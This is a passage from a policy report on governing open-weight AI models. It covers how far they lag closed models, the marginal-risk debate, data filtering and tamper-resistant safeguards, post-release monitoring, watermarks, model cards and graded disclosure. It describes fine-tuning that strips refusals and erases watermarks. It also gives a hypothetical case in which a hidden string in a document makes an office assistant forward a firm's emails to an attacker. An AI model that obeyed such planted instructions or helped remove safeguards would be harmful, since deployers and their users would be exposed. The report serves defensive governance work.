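The best open-weight models are now roughly three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026), published in September, puts the lag at about 4.4 months by the length of task that models can complete, and cites an average of about four months for general ability from the research group Epoch AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

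The lag is longer in hacking. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A developer should look up the gap in the area it is worried about, because an overall average can overstate or understate it.

These figures make OpenAI's 2025 reasoning harder to repeat. Wallace and colleagues could say that their worst-case model was no better than o3, which was below High. But in July 2025, shortly before gpt-oss came out, OpenAI began treating a newer hosted system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry. With a lag of months, open models should have caught up with that system's general ability by about mid-2026. They may not have caught up in biology, but a developer at the open frontier today can't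 assume that its model is below the danger level, so it has to test.

The gap also gives open-weight developers some warning. If a company finds that its new hosted model can do something dangerous, they have perhaps half a year to prepare for the same result in their own tests.

### Does each release raise the baseline for the next?

The main objection to relying on marginal risk is the OECD's warning that small additions mount up. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a dangerous test, and experts agree that a score of 50 would make real attacks much easier. Four developers in turn publish models that score 43, 46, 49 and 52. Each can truthfully say that it added only three points, and no single developer feels responsible, but together they have raised the best open score past 50. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about open releases.

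Defenders of marginal risk reasonably reply that a developer controls only its own release. If a model that scores 49 is already public, withholding another with the same score protects hardly anyone and deprives people of whatever the new model does better. On this view, small increases in risk across successive releases are a reason to worry about the total, but not to blame a release that adds nothing to it.

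The reply works for a model that only equals existing ones. It does not excuse the developer whose model scores 52, or even the one whose model scores 46, because each moves the baseline for later developers. Models with equal scores can also pose different risks, since a new model may be cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison ignored such differences.

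A developer can account for both total risk and marginal risk, the risk its release adds, by setting a fixed limit on the worst its model may be able to do, whatever others have published, and using marginal risk to decide cases below that limit. Tse and colleagues propose something like this with three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes in full after checking that even maliciously altered versions would pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, it restricts access or releases in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one because it has fewer protections. They also want developers to review periodically whether a series of small steps has changed the overall risk.

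Their framework fits less well with this where it scales testing effort to a model's distance from the closed frontier, with only light measures for models "well below" it. That is reasonable when the frontier is fairly safe, but if the frontier has moved far past the danger level, a model well behind it may be dangerous too. Distance from a fixed ceiling would be a better guide to how much testing a model needs.

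### Can safeguards survive modification?

A developer would have much less to fear from modified models if it could build in safeguards that were hard to remove. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, though one approach has shown some promise.

Developers add most safeguards after a model has already learned from its training data, so the model still contains the dangerous knowledge and the safeguards only make it harder to reach. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the standard methods within dozens of small fine-tuning steps. The best methods have lasted several hundred steps when independent testers attacked them.

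Filtering instead keeps dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained some on ordinary data. For others, they first removed biology documents that could help with weapons, using a keyword list and, in some versions, a small model that checked the documents the keywords flagged. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training.

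The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests and much worse on questions about dangerous biology. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), meant to teach them the missing knowledge. They were more than ten times as resistant as the late-stage safeguards the researchers tried.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge considerable limits. Their models were small and weak for their size, and multiple-choice questions only roughly measure how dangerous a model is. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. 10,000 training steps is not many for an attacker who can already run 100. The researchers suspect that an attacker's main obstacle would be getting high-quality data on dangerous topics, but they have not tested this. Filtering also seems not to work for behaviour that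 needs no precise knowledge, such as producing abusive text, so it offers little against several of the societal risks in Action 1.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered out harmful material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way, and found no clear difference in biology. This may be because OpenAI reduced the biology text rather than removing it. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that results may depend on the details of the filter, which they note developers seldom publish.

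Two studies from October 2026 give mixed evidence on filtering pretraining data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at tasks involving viruses without harming their performance on other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models. This evidence is useful to developers of specialised biology tools. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the Deep Ignorance models and found that the advantage of filtering could disappear under different test conditions. With only three runs for each comparison, the experiments do not show that filtering never works, but they do undermine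 the best-known evidence that its effects last.

Filtering training data is still worthwhile for a developer that trains its own model, since it is inexpensive and seems to do little harm. The developer has to decide on filtering before training begins, so the choice of data is an early point for review under Action 1. But the developer should not assume that filtering will prevent dangerous capabilities. If the worst-case version of the model performs poorly on dangerous tasks, that result is somewhat reassuring, whatever the cause.

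### What a small developer can do

Most organisations lack the specialist training tools, computing budget and panels of scientists to repeat what OpenAI did. The G7 does not expect them to, because it asks only for effort "commensurate to the risks", and the risks are modest for most small developers.

For example, a ten-person firm that wants to publish an open model it has fine-tuned to summarise insurance claims should first compare it with the best open models on a few public tests, including one or two on dangerous subjects. If the firm's model is clearly weaker, there is a strong argument for light testing, because an attacker would do better to start from one of the stronger models.

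The firm should then test the effect of fine-tuning by giving the model the same set of harmful requests before and after. This takes an afternoon or two and would show whether the insurance data weakened the model's refusals. The firm should also check for risks specific to insurance, such as the model revealing claimants' personal details or treating some groups unfairly.

The firm probably cannot build a worst-case version of the model, but it can approximate one with little effort by assuming that the refusals will disappear. It would ignore the refusal rate and test the model's knowledge with harmless questions on related subjects, which the model will usually answer. The original developer may have published worst-case results, but the firm can rely on them only if its own training did not add dangerous knowledge.

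Outside testing is also more affordable than it sounds. A university group or another small company could review the test plan and spend a week trying to break the model. The firm could also let a few customers use a hosted version for a month before it publishes the weights. It should write down beforehand what result would make it stop the release, since it will be tempted to explain away a bad result once a launch date is set. It can then include the results in the model card.

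None of this would be enough for a small company whose model is among the best open models in the world, or is unusually good at designing proteins. The G7's phrase ties the effort to the risks and does not mention the developer's budget. Such a company needs serious worst-case tests, with help from outside specialists if it has none of its own. If it cannot get these tests done, it can offer the model as a hosted service until it can.

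## What can a developer monitor and fix after the weights are out?

After publishing weights, a developer can't monitor most use or force a fix onto existing copies, but it can still learn of faults, warn people and release corrected versions. How much of Action 2 it can still carry out depends largely on whom a fault hurts. People will usually want a fix that protects them, but someone misusing a model has no reason to install a fix that would prevent the misuse.

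### The four parts of Action 2

The G7 says developers "should" monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse after deployment, and act on what they find. In softer terms, it encourages them to consider helping outsiders find and report faults, for instance by paying bounties to people who report flaws responsibly. It also encourages them to keep records of reported incidents and to reduce the risks "in collaboration with other stakeholders".

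| Part of Action 2 | A developer that hosts the model | A developer that only publishes weights | What open release takes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Scans requests and notices patterns across accounts | Follows public signs such as downloads, derivatives and news | Sight of private use |
| Invite reports | Runs a reporting form and bounties, but testers usually see only the model's answers | Runs the same form and bounties, and testers can examine the weights too | Nothing |
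| Keep records | Combines outside reports with its own logs | Records what other people report | The logs that would show how often a fault occurs |
| Mitigate | Changes the model for everyone at once and closes accounts | Publishes a corrected version and a warning | The power to put the correction into effect |

Some developers both host a model and publish its weights. Abuse of the hosted version gives them an idea of what people may be doing with downloaded copies, and Tse and colleagues recommend using this kind of indirect signal. It will miss a lot, because anyone planning serious misuse has reason to avoid the developer's servers.

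### What download counts and family trees show

Download counts on model-sharing sites are the easiest public sign of use to follow. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face logs from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day. For many comparisons they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody is really using.

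Even an accurate download count is only a rough measure of a model's popularity. One download may serve a hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and it counts the same whether the user writes poems or scams. Many downloads also bypass the developer's own page. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models to run more efficiently accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

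People who upload a model to Hugging Face can also state which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these statements to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site. One example, IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives. People had made 18 of them directly from IBM's model, 5 by fine-tuning and 13 by quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The other 128 descended from two of the fine-tuned versions, so IBM would have missed them if it had checked only the models made directly from its own.

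Developers also learn less from the model cards of each successive generation of derivatives. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card was on average about half as long as its parent model's, and that about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

These trees include only what uploaders choose to declare, so anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the field blank. Researchers can sometimes identify a model's parent from its weights. But Casper and colleagues estimate that charting Hugging Face this way would take millions of model comparisons, and most methods can't yet handle a model made by merging several others. Neither approach can find copies that people never upload.

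A developer could still use these records to list the most popular derivatives of its model every month or so, then run a fixed set of harmful requests on each. This would show whether versions with weak safeguards are spreading, though not who is using them.

### Reports from outsiders

Inviting reports is the part of Action 2 that open release helps. Outside testers can examine an open model's internal workings and, as Tse and colleagues point out, attack it with the same public tools a real attacker would use. They don't need the developer's permission, and they can keep testing an old model long after the developer has lost interest in it.

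To run a bounty, a developer must specify which faults count, provide a private address for reports, promise a reply by a certain time, and agree with the finder on when to make the fault public. It should also accept all kinds of reports in one place. At three workshops on monitoring AI systems held by NIST, the US standards agency, participants said it was still unclear where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw (NIST, 2026). The G7 wants reporting channels to be open to "a diverse set of stakeholders", where appropriate. A form that only a security engineer could fill in would exclude, for example, a teacher who notices a homework helper giving dangerous advice.

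Developers can also search public incident databases for their models. The OECD, the Partnership on AI (a non-profit) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each run one. NIST notes that each database has its own criteria, and workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers. A more basic problem with open models is that the victim of a scam email usually cannot tell which model wrote it, so the report may never mention the model.

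The developer should record which version each report concerns, how to reproduce the fault and what it did in response. Sharing those records with authorities and other developers comes under Action 4. Without logs, the developer can't look up what happened and has to recreate the fault from the reporter's description. This is easy if a prompt always fails, but hard if something went wrong once in a long conversation.

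### Why a corrected version does not repair old copies

Downloaded weights do not update automatically. A corrected version is a separate file, often a very large one, which each user has to hear about, download, test and install.

Derivatives are harder to repair. If a law firm has fine-tuned version 1.0 of a model, its model consists of version 1.0's weights with many small changes. Switching to version 1.1 would remove the fault but discard the firm's fine-tuning. The firm has to repeat the fine-tuning on version 1.1 and test the result, and then anyone who built on the firm's model has to do the same. A quantised copy is easier to update because its maker only has to convert the new file.

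Many users will not bother to update their models. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of 1,411 developers, 24% named ongoing maintenance and updates as a difficulty. Publishers also seem to lose interest in updating the weights. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites research on Hugging Face that found that, as models age, their owners change the weights less and less compared with the documentation.

### Companies that host the model

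A developer's best chance of fixing many copies at once is through the companies that sell access to open models. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights. When a hosting company installs a corrected version, all its customers get it. The company can also add content filters and enforce acceptable-use rules, which the UK AI Security Institute lists among the tools of whoever controls access to a model.

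This matters most for the largest models, which few people have the computing power to run at home, and much less for small models that can run on a laptop.

If the developer published the weights under a permissive licence, it can't require a hosting company to install an update. It also can't count on seeing the company's logs because, as NIST notes, they may contain personal data that the company can't legally share without consent. Before release, when hosting companies are keen to offer the new model, a developer should therefore get a named contact at each one and agree with them on how to handle private warnings.

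### From discovery to partial repair

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 organisations use an open model in office assistants. In March, a university researcher discovers that the model follows any instructions that come after a certain string of symbols hidden in a document. An attacker could email such a document to a firm, and the assistant might forward the firm's other emails to the attacker.

The researcher sends the developer a private report. Within two days, the developer reproduces the fault in its own copy and in 17 of the 20 most popular derivatives. It pays the bounty and privately warns the main hosting companies, which start to block the string within a week. Meanwhile, it fine-tunes the model to ignore the string. The researcher tests the result and finds a variant of the string that still works, so the developer trains the model again. In late April, it publishes version 1.1 with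 a security advisory, a public notice that explains which versions have the fault, how to check for it, and what to do if you can't update (in this case, delete the string before the document reaches the model).

By the end of July, the position might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| How organisations use the model | Number | Protected | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a hosting company | 600 | 600 | 0 |
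| On their own machines, unchanged | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| As a fine-tuned derivative | 150 | 40 | 110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 790 | 210 |

The developer has done everything that could reasonably be expected under Action 2, but about a fifth of the organisations are still exposed. They may be in more danger than before, because the advisory revealed the string to attackers. But if the developer had said nothing, the organisations with their own copies would not have known to update. The usual compromise is to delay the advisory until the largest users have the fix, as the developer did here. If it had offered the model only through its own servers, it could have protected all 1,000 organisations on the day the fix was ready.

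The developer could reach more users with its advisory by gating the download, so that people must accept conditions or give their details before they get the file. It would then have a list of addresses. But gated models made up only about 3.6% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues studied, and the list would not include people who got the model from a repackager.

### Misuse, removal requests and licences

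In the example, everyone except the attacker wanted the fault gone. Misuse is different because the user is the one causing harm and has no reason to update. A fraudster who likes how version 1.0 writes scam emails will keep using it after a safer version is released.

A developer can ask a hosting site to remove a harmful derivative, but it must first find the derivative and show that it breaks the site's rules or the original licence, then wait for a decision. Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that violate their policies, partly because there are so many. Anyone who already has the file can upload it again under another name. Removal is still worth requesting because most people who want a model without safeguards will look for a ready-made one, and some will give up if it is hard to find.

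Licences are a weaker tool than they appear. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 does not limit what people use the model for, so a developer that chose one can only appeal to the site's own rules. Other licences forbid certain uses, such as surveillance, but the restrictions often disappear as people pass the model on:

- Laufer and colleagues looked at 320,065 pairs of models and their direct derivatives. The licence changed in 15% of them, generally to looser terms. Google's Gemma licence, which requires people to pass on its restrictions, most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions.
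- Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed models into software applications, in an audit of 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, the application's makers dropped restrictive terms and used a permissive licence.
- *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically for machine learning, which often prohibit particular uses, carried over in only 4.2% of such steps.

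These studies measured labels, so they do not show that anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose. Relabelling a model probably doesn't cancel the original terms, but the next user may never see them, and the developer is unlikely to find out. Participants in NIST's workshops said that many organisations do not monitor for breaches of their terms. *Don't Trust the Label* advises anyone who needs others to comply to add a contract or gate the download. Both measures help with companies that have a reputation to protect, but they do little to stop an anonymous fraudster.

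### Is Action 2 unworkable for open weights?

Everything a developer can still do after it publishes the weights arguably depends on somebody else's goodwill. One participant told NIST that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". According to *Beyond the Binary*, the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that developers have trouble monitoring misuse of open-weight models, and instead encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. On this view, a bounty page may do some harm by making a developer look in control.

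The opposing argument is that a single company's staff look for the problems they expect, in the languages they speak, for as long as the product makes money. Thousands of outsiders with full access will try things the staff would never think of. Tse and colleagues cite scholars who argue that flaws in open models are found and fixed sooner, but they add that this depends on outsiders having the skills and coordination to act on what they find. The claim is more an argument than a measurement, since they give no count of flaws found in comparable open and hosted models.

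Each case seems right about a different problem. Outsiders are good at finding vulnerabilities but much worse at finding misuse, because the people responsible keep it private. Many users who want a vulnerability fixed will eventually get the fix. The G7's wording fits this difference. Under the heading of Action 2, developers should deal with vulnerabilities, but with incidents and patterns of misuse only "where appropriate". An open-weight developer can handle vulnerabilities reasonably well after release, but it has to deal with most misuse beforehand, through the tests and safeguards in Action 1 or by deciding not to publish the weights.

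### Why a service's labels do not travel with the weights

Under Action 7, the G7 asks developers for "reliable" ways to identify AI-generated content, where technically feasible. Companies that host a model can attach a label to each file it produces or put a hidden watermark in the text.

A common way to watermark text is to bias the choice of each word. The model's weights give every possible next word a probability, and separate software picks one. The service uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, differently at each step, and makes the software more likely to pick green ones. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an ordinary 200-word text will contain about 50 green words. A watermarked text might contain 90, which would almost never happen by chance. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green words.

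This separate software applies the nudge, so people who download only the weights have no watermark to remove.

### Watermarks trained into the weights

Developers can instead build the watermark into the weights. One way is to train the model to imitate the nudged choices, so that it favours green words by itself. Another, called GaussMark, adds a secret pattern of small random changes to some of the weights. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested several such methods in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, using Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. They watermarked the model, modified it as ordinary users do, and had it write 100 short texts. The table shows how many of the texts the detector recognised when it was set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts.

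| Change to the model | Trained to imitate nudged choices | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning (deleting half the weights) | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merger with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on maths problems | 55% | 66% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on general web text | 22% | 29% |

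Both watermarks survived quantisation and pruning well, since these compression methods are designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Merging and fine-tuning did far more damage, even though neither was intended to remove the watermarks. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that no existing method was durable enough. They made a watermark more durable in a much smaller model by training it in with over 200 times as much text, but this would be expensive for a large model, and long fine-tuning still weakened the watermark.

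Newer methods have improved on this without solving it. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) addresses merging, a common practice with over 40,000 merged models shared on Hugging Face. Its method temporarily blends the model with its unmarked original at each step of training, and trains the model so that the blend carries the watermark too. With one popular way of merging, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average. But fine-tuning marked models on a subject such as maths still cut detection in that subject from about 98% to between 15% and 25%, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. *OpenStamp* (2026) presents another method, which held up better than three rivals when its developers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 60 million tokens of web text, but all four watermarks weakened.

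A detector that catches a fifth of watermarked texts is no use to a teacher with one suspicious essay, but it could help a social media company investigate 1,000 posts from one network of accounts. For posts as long as the test texts, the detector would flag about 10 by chance if a watermarked model had written none of them, and about 200 if it had written them all. A watermark that has mostly faded may therefore reveal a large disinformation campaign, but the people behind one would probably use one of the many models without a watermark.

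### What "where technically feasible" excuses

The qualifier clearly excuses a developer for lacking an indestructible watermark, because nobody has one. It also excuses the developer when someone else removes the watermark by fine-tuning the model.

Action 7 still applies to developers who release open weights. They might argue that it doesn't, because the G7 asks for "reliable" mechanisms and none is feasible when ordinary fine-tuning can erase a watermark. But many people run models unchanged or only compressed, and for them a trained-in watermark works about as well as one added by a service. Developers can also provide an online tool that checks texts for the watermark without revealing the key, and they can label the output of their own hosted versions. The G7 separately asks developers to collaborate and invest in research on these methods, as appropriate, which they can do however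 they release their models.

Few open-weight developers seem to have tried to make their models traceable after release. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of 16 prominent open models, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, and found no mention of a watermark in the weights or any other means of tracing the model.

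## What information should a developer publish and share about an open model?

A developer should publish what anyone downloading the model needs to use it sensibly, and share details that would mainly help an attacker only with people who can help address the risks. In Action 3, the G7 asks developers to publish transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases". Action 4 covers sharing information with other developers, governments, civil society and academia. This information includes evaluation reports and details of dangerous capabilities, incidents and attempts to get round safeguards.

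The two actions overlap, since the G7 also mentions informing the public under Action 4. The main difference is that a transparency report goes to everyone at once, while under Action 4 a developer can choose who sees what and also learns from others. The public report should say if a model often gets drug doses wrong, but if a tester finds a quick way to strip out its safeguards, the developer should first tell the people who can limit the damage.

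### Why documentation matters more for a download

A hospital that downloads a model becomes its deployer, because the hospital's staff choose the filters, settings and version that the developer's staff would choose for a hosted model. The hospital's staff can learn almost nothing about where the model fails by reading the weights.

A hospital that downloads an open model can test it more deeply than a hosted one. But its staff will find only the faults they think to look for, and they won't know what the developer's testers found unless the developer shares it. A small clinic may not test the model at all. Most people who download a model rely mainly on the developer's documents to learn its limits.

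Omissions in a model's documentation also tend to carry over to its derivatives. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to have shorter model cards than their parent models, so their makers rarely fill gaps that the original developer left.

### What a model card needs under Action 3

The model card is the natural place for this information because it sits beside the download, although the G7 does not use the term "model card". The left column of the table follows the wording of Action 3, and the right column lists suggested ways to meet it for an open model.

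| What the G7 asks for | What to put in an open model's card |
|---|---|
| Details of evaluations for safety, security, societal and human-rights risks | Each test's name, settings and score, including scores after fine-tuning has removed the refusals |
| Capabilities, and limitations that affect appropriate use | Error rates by task and language, and how much accuracy compressed copies lose |
| Appropriate and inappropriate uses | Uses the developer tested, uses it advises against, and uses that need an extra filter |
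| Effects on safety and society, such as bias, discrimination and threats to privacy | Results for different groups of people, and whether the model repeats personal data from its training |
| Results of red-teaming on whether the model was ready to leave development | Who attacked the model, for how long, what they broke, and why the developer still published |
| Information clear enough for deployers and users to interpret the output | Recommended settings, the expected format for questions, and warnings in plain language |
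| Regular updates | Version number, known faults and a contact address |

If the developer also hosts the model, it should list the protections in its hosted service that are not included in the download. Otherwise a company may test the hosted version, find its outputs acceptable, and then install the weights without the filters that helped produce those results.

Specific statements about a model's limitations are much more useful than general ones such as "The model may make mistakes", which is true of every model. For example, a pharmacy that reads "In our test, the model gave a wrong dose in 18 of 100 Japanese questions about children's medicines" (an invented figure) would know not to use the model for that. The developer should also list what it did not test, because readers may assume the model has no problems in areas the developer doesn't mention.

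The G7 does not define a "significant" release. A new model clearly qualifies, but a spelling correction in the model card does not. A sensible test for cases in between is whether the change could alter any result in the card. Fine-tuning could, so it calls for new tests and a new entry. Compression could too, but a short note on lost accuracy is usually enough.

### Do open weights make a developer transparent?

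In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. They asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's model and gave a point for each adequate disclosure. Of the questions, 34 concern what went into the model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use.

Seven companies prepared their own answers. For the other six, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then respond, and these responses raised scores by almost ten points on average.

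| Flagship model | Companies and scores | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 50 | 32 |
| Closed weights | Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 35 | 37 |

Open developers have the higher average, but the typical open developer scored slightly below the typical closed one. IBM accounts for much of the difference: without it, the open average falls to 39. (The grouping depends on the flagship alone. OpenAI counts as closed because the researchers scored its o3 model.)

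The type of customer a company serves seems to explain a high score better than how it releases its models. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and Writer does not publish the weights of its flagship model. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it.

### What open developers leave out

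The next table shows the percentage of points that each open developer earned on five topics, with two closed developers for comparison.

| Topic | IBM | AI21 Labs | Meta | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Anthropic (closed) | OpenAI (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and origin of the model | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Size and make-up of the training data | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
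| Risks | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 80 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Monitoring after release | 100 | 71 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 71 |

All five open developers described their model's design in detail, and none of the closed ones did. This is unsurprising, since people need to know a model's design to run its weights. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed far less about risks and safeguards, which are the main subject of Action 3. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed much more on those topics for their closed models.

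DeepSeek, for example, released results for its R1 model on more than a dozen tests of ability, according to the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, which publishes the index. The researchers found no results from risk tests, no named outside testers, and no level of risk at which DeepSeek would hold a model back. They gave it a point for listing the risks it considers. The list on its policy page includes bias, privacy and false statements, but not weapons or hacking. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

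Among the open developers, only IBM and AI21 Labs earned the point for testing risks before release and publishing the results with the model. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* shows that AI21 Labs earned it by linking to another company's safety leaderboard. AI21 Labs also earned a point on protection against theft by explaining that anyone can download its model. The index measures disclosure, so a company can earn points by stating that it has no safeguards.

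Some of the low scores may also reflect a lack of cooperation. Companies that wrote their own reports generally did better, although Meta wrote its own and scored only 31. The researchers may have missed documents from Alibaba and DeepSeek, even though a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra search.

Training data is the other large gap. Alibaba disclosed that it trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, but Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives it no point for explaining how it acquired them. The index covers models from the first half of 2025, and newer ones seem no better. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the account of training data that the open-source definition requires.

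A developer can follow Action 3 without publishing its data, which is not on the G7's list. Keeping the data secret still makes a model card less reliable. If the questions in a test were also in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, in which case its score will overstate its ability. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions.

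### The conflict inside Action 4

Suppose a developer learns, a month after publishing a model, that a short fine-tuning run on public papers makes it good at planning the production of a toxin. If the developer shared this finding, chemical suppliers could screen orders more carefully, hosting companies could watch for suspicious requests, and other developers could check their own models. But anyone who already has the weights could repeat the fine-tuning the same evening. Some copies will never get a fix, so a full account of the problem stays useful to attackers for as long as people keep those copies.

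There are still good reasons to disclose. Attackers also have the weights and may find the capability themselves, in which case withholding the finding only leaves defenders uninformed. Developers may also withhold a result because it is embarrassing and claim they did so out of caution. But published instructions spare attackers the skill, time and money needed to find a capability themselves.

Developers can ease this conflict by separating the finding from the method. Defenders benefit most from knowing that the capability exists, how serious it is and which versions have it. The exact prompts and training data are more useful to attackers. OpenAI did something like this with gpt-oss when it published scores for the worst-case versions but kept those versions private.

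This is also a reason not to treat a perfect transparency score as the goal. Wan and colleagues give a point to developers that publish the code and prompts for all their risk tests so that outsiders can repeat them, and only IBM earned it. Full publication is a good standard for tests of bias, but publishing tests of weapons knowledge could help attackers. The G7 asks for responsible sharing, which leaves room to withhold such material.

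### Sharing in grades

The usual answer is graded sharing, in which people get more detail the more they need it and the more the developer can trust them. In the toxin example, the developer might divide the information like this:

| Who receives it | What they learn |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Which versions have a serious chemical risk, and what users should do |
| Hosting companies | The kinds of request to block, and signs of misuse to look for |
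| Other developers and vetted researchers | How to test for the capability, without the most dangerous examples |
| Government weapons specialists | The full method and results |

The system depends on recipients keeping secrets, which becomes harder as their number grows. Some makers of derivative models need a warning urgently, but the developer knows many of these makers only by a username, and one of them may be the attacker. The developer should usually give them the public version plus any filter they can install without learning the attack method.

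Graded sharing also suits large companies better than small ones, because a large company may have a security team, lawyers who can draft a confidentiality agreement, and a contact in government. A ten-person firm may have none of these and may be unable to tell whether its finding is dangerous. If it thinks it must either publish everything or tell nobody, it will probably tell nobody.

Industry groups help their members but leave out many developers. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading AI companies, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Wan and colleagues list six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Several of them publish open weights, but the list does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, IBM, AI21 Labs or any Japanese company.

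A small developer that has contacts at hosting companies can also find a contact at a government institute before release and ask how to send confidential material. If it later reports something alarming and nobody replies, it can still publish a short warning that leaves out the method. Action 4 also lets developers protect intellectual property, so the developer does not have to reveal a client's data to describe a fault, but it should not use that protection to justify withholding the fault itself.

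### Between base models and derivatives

People who make derivatives of an open model need to know how the developer of the original, or base model, trained and tested it. The base developer needs to learn from them what happened after further training, because it can't test the results for every possible use.

To pass information on to people who build derivatives, the base developer needs to give each version a permanent name and publish warnings in one place that people can follow. The maker of a derivative should name the exact version it started from. In its own model card, it can then separate what it copied from the base model's card, what it changed, and what it retested. The changes matter most because a copied safety score may no longer be accurate after them.

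All five open developers in the index disclosed which model, if any, their flagship was built from. DeepSeek, for instance, named DeepSeek-V3-Base as the starting point for R1. Anyone who finds a fault in V3-Base can therefore trace it forward to R1, and then to derivatives of R1 whose makers also disclose their origin.

Firms that modify a model also need to send information back to its developer. For example, a firm might fine-tune a base model on 20,000 ordinary customer-service conversations and find that it now refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, down from 95 (these numbers are also invented). The firm should report both figures to the base developer, along with the version, the training method and the general type of data, but it need not send the conversations.

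The base developer can repeat the experiment with other harmless data. If the refusals weaken again, the fault probably lies in the base model and affects other derivatives too. The developer can then add a warning to the model card, suggest a remedy, and tell the makers of the most popular derivatives. If the refusals don't weaken, the cause is more likely the firm's data or method.

Few open developers have set up a way to receive reports of flaws or misuse. Alibaba and DeepSeek scored zero on all seven questions about monitoring after release, including how to report a flaw or misuse and how the company responds. DeepSeek's website had a button for reporting vulnerabilities, but it led to an email address with no stated policy on replies or disclosure. Many model pages also have a public discussion board, which is fine for ordinary bugs but a bad place to explain how to remove safeguards.

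### Who can receive a report in 2026?

The G7 mentions "relevant public authorities" in Action 4 but names none, and it sets no deadline or common format for reporting incidents. The right recipient for a report depends on what the developer has found.

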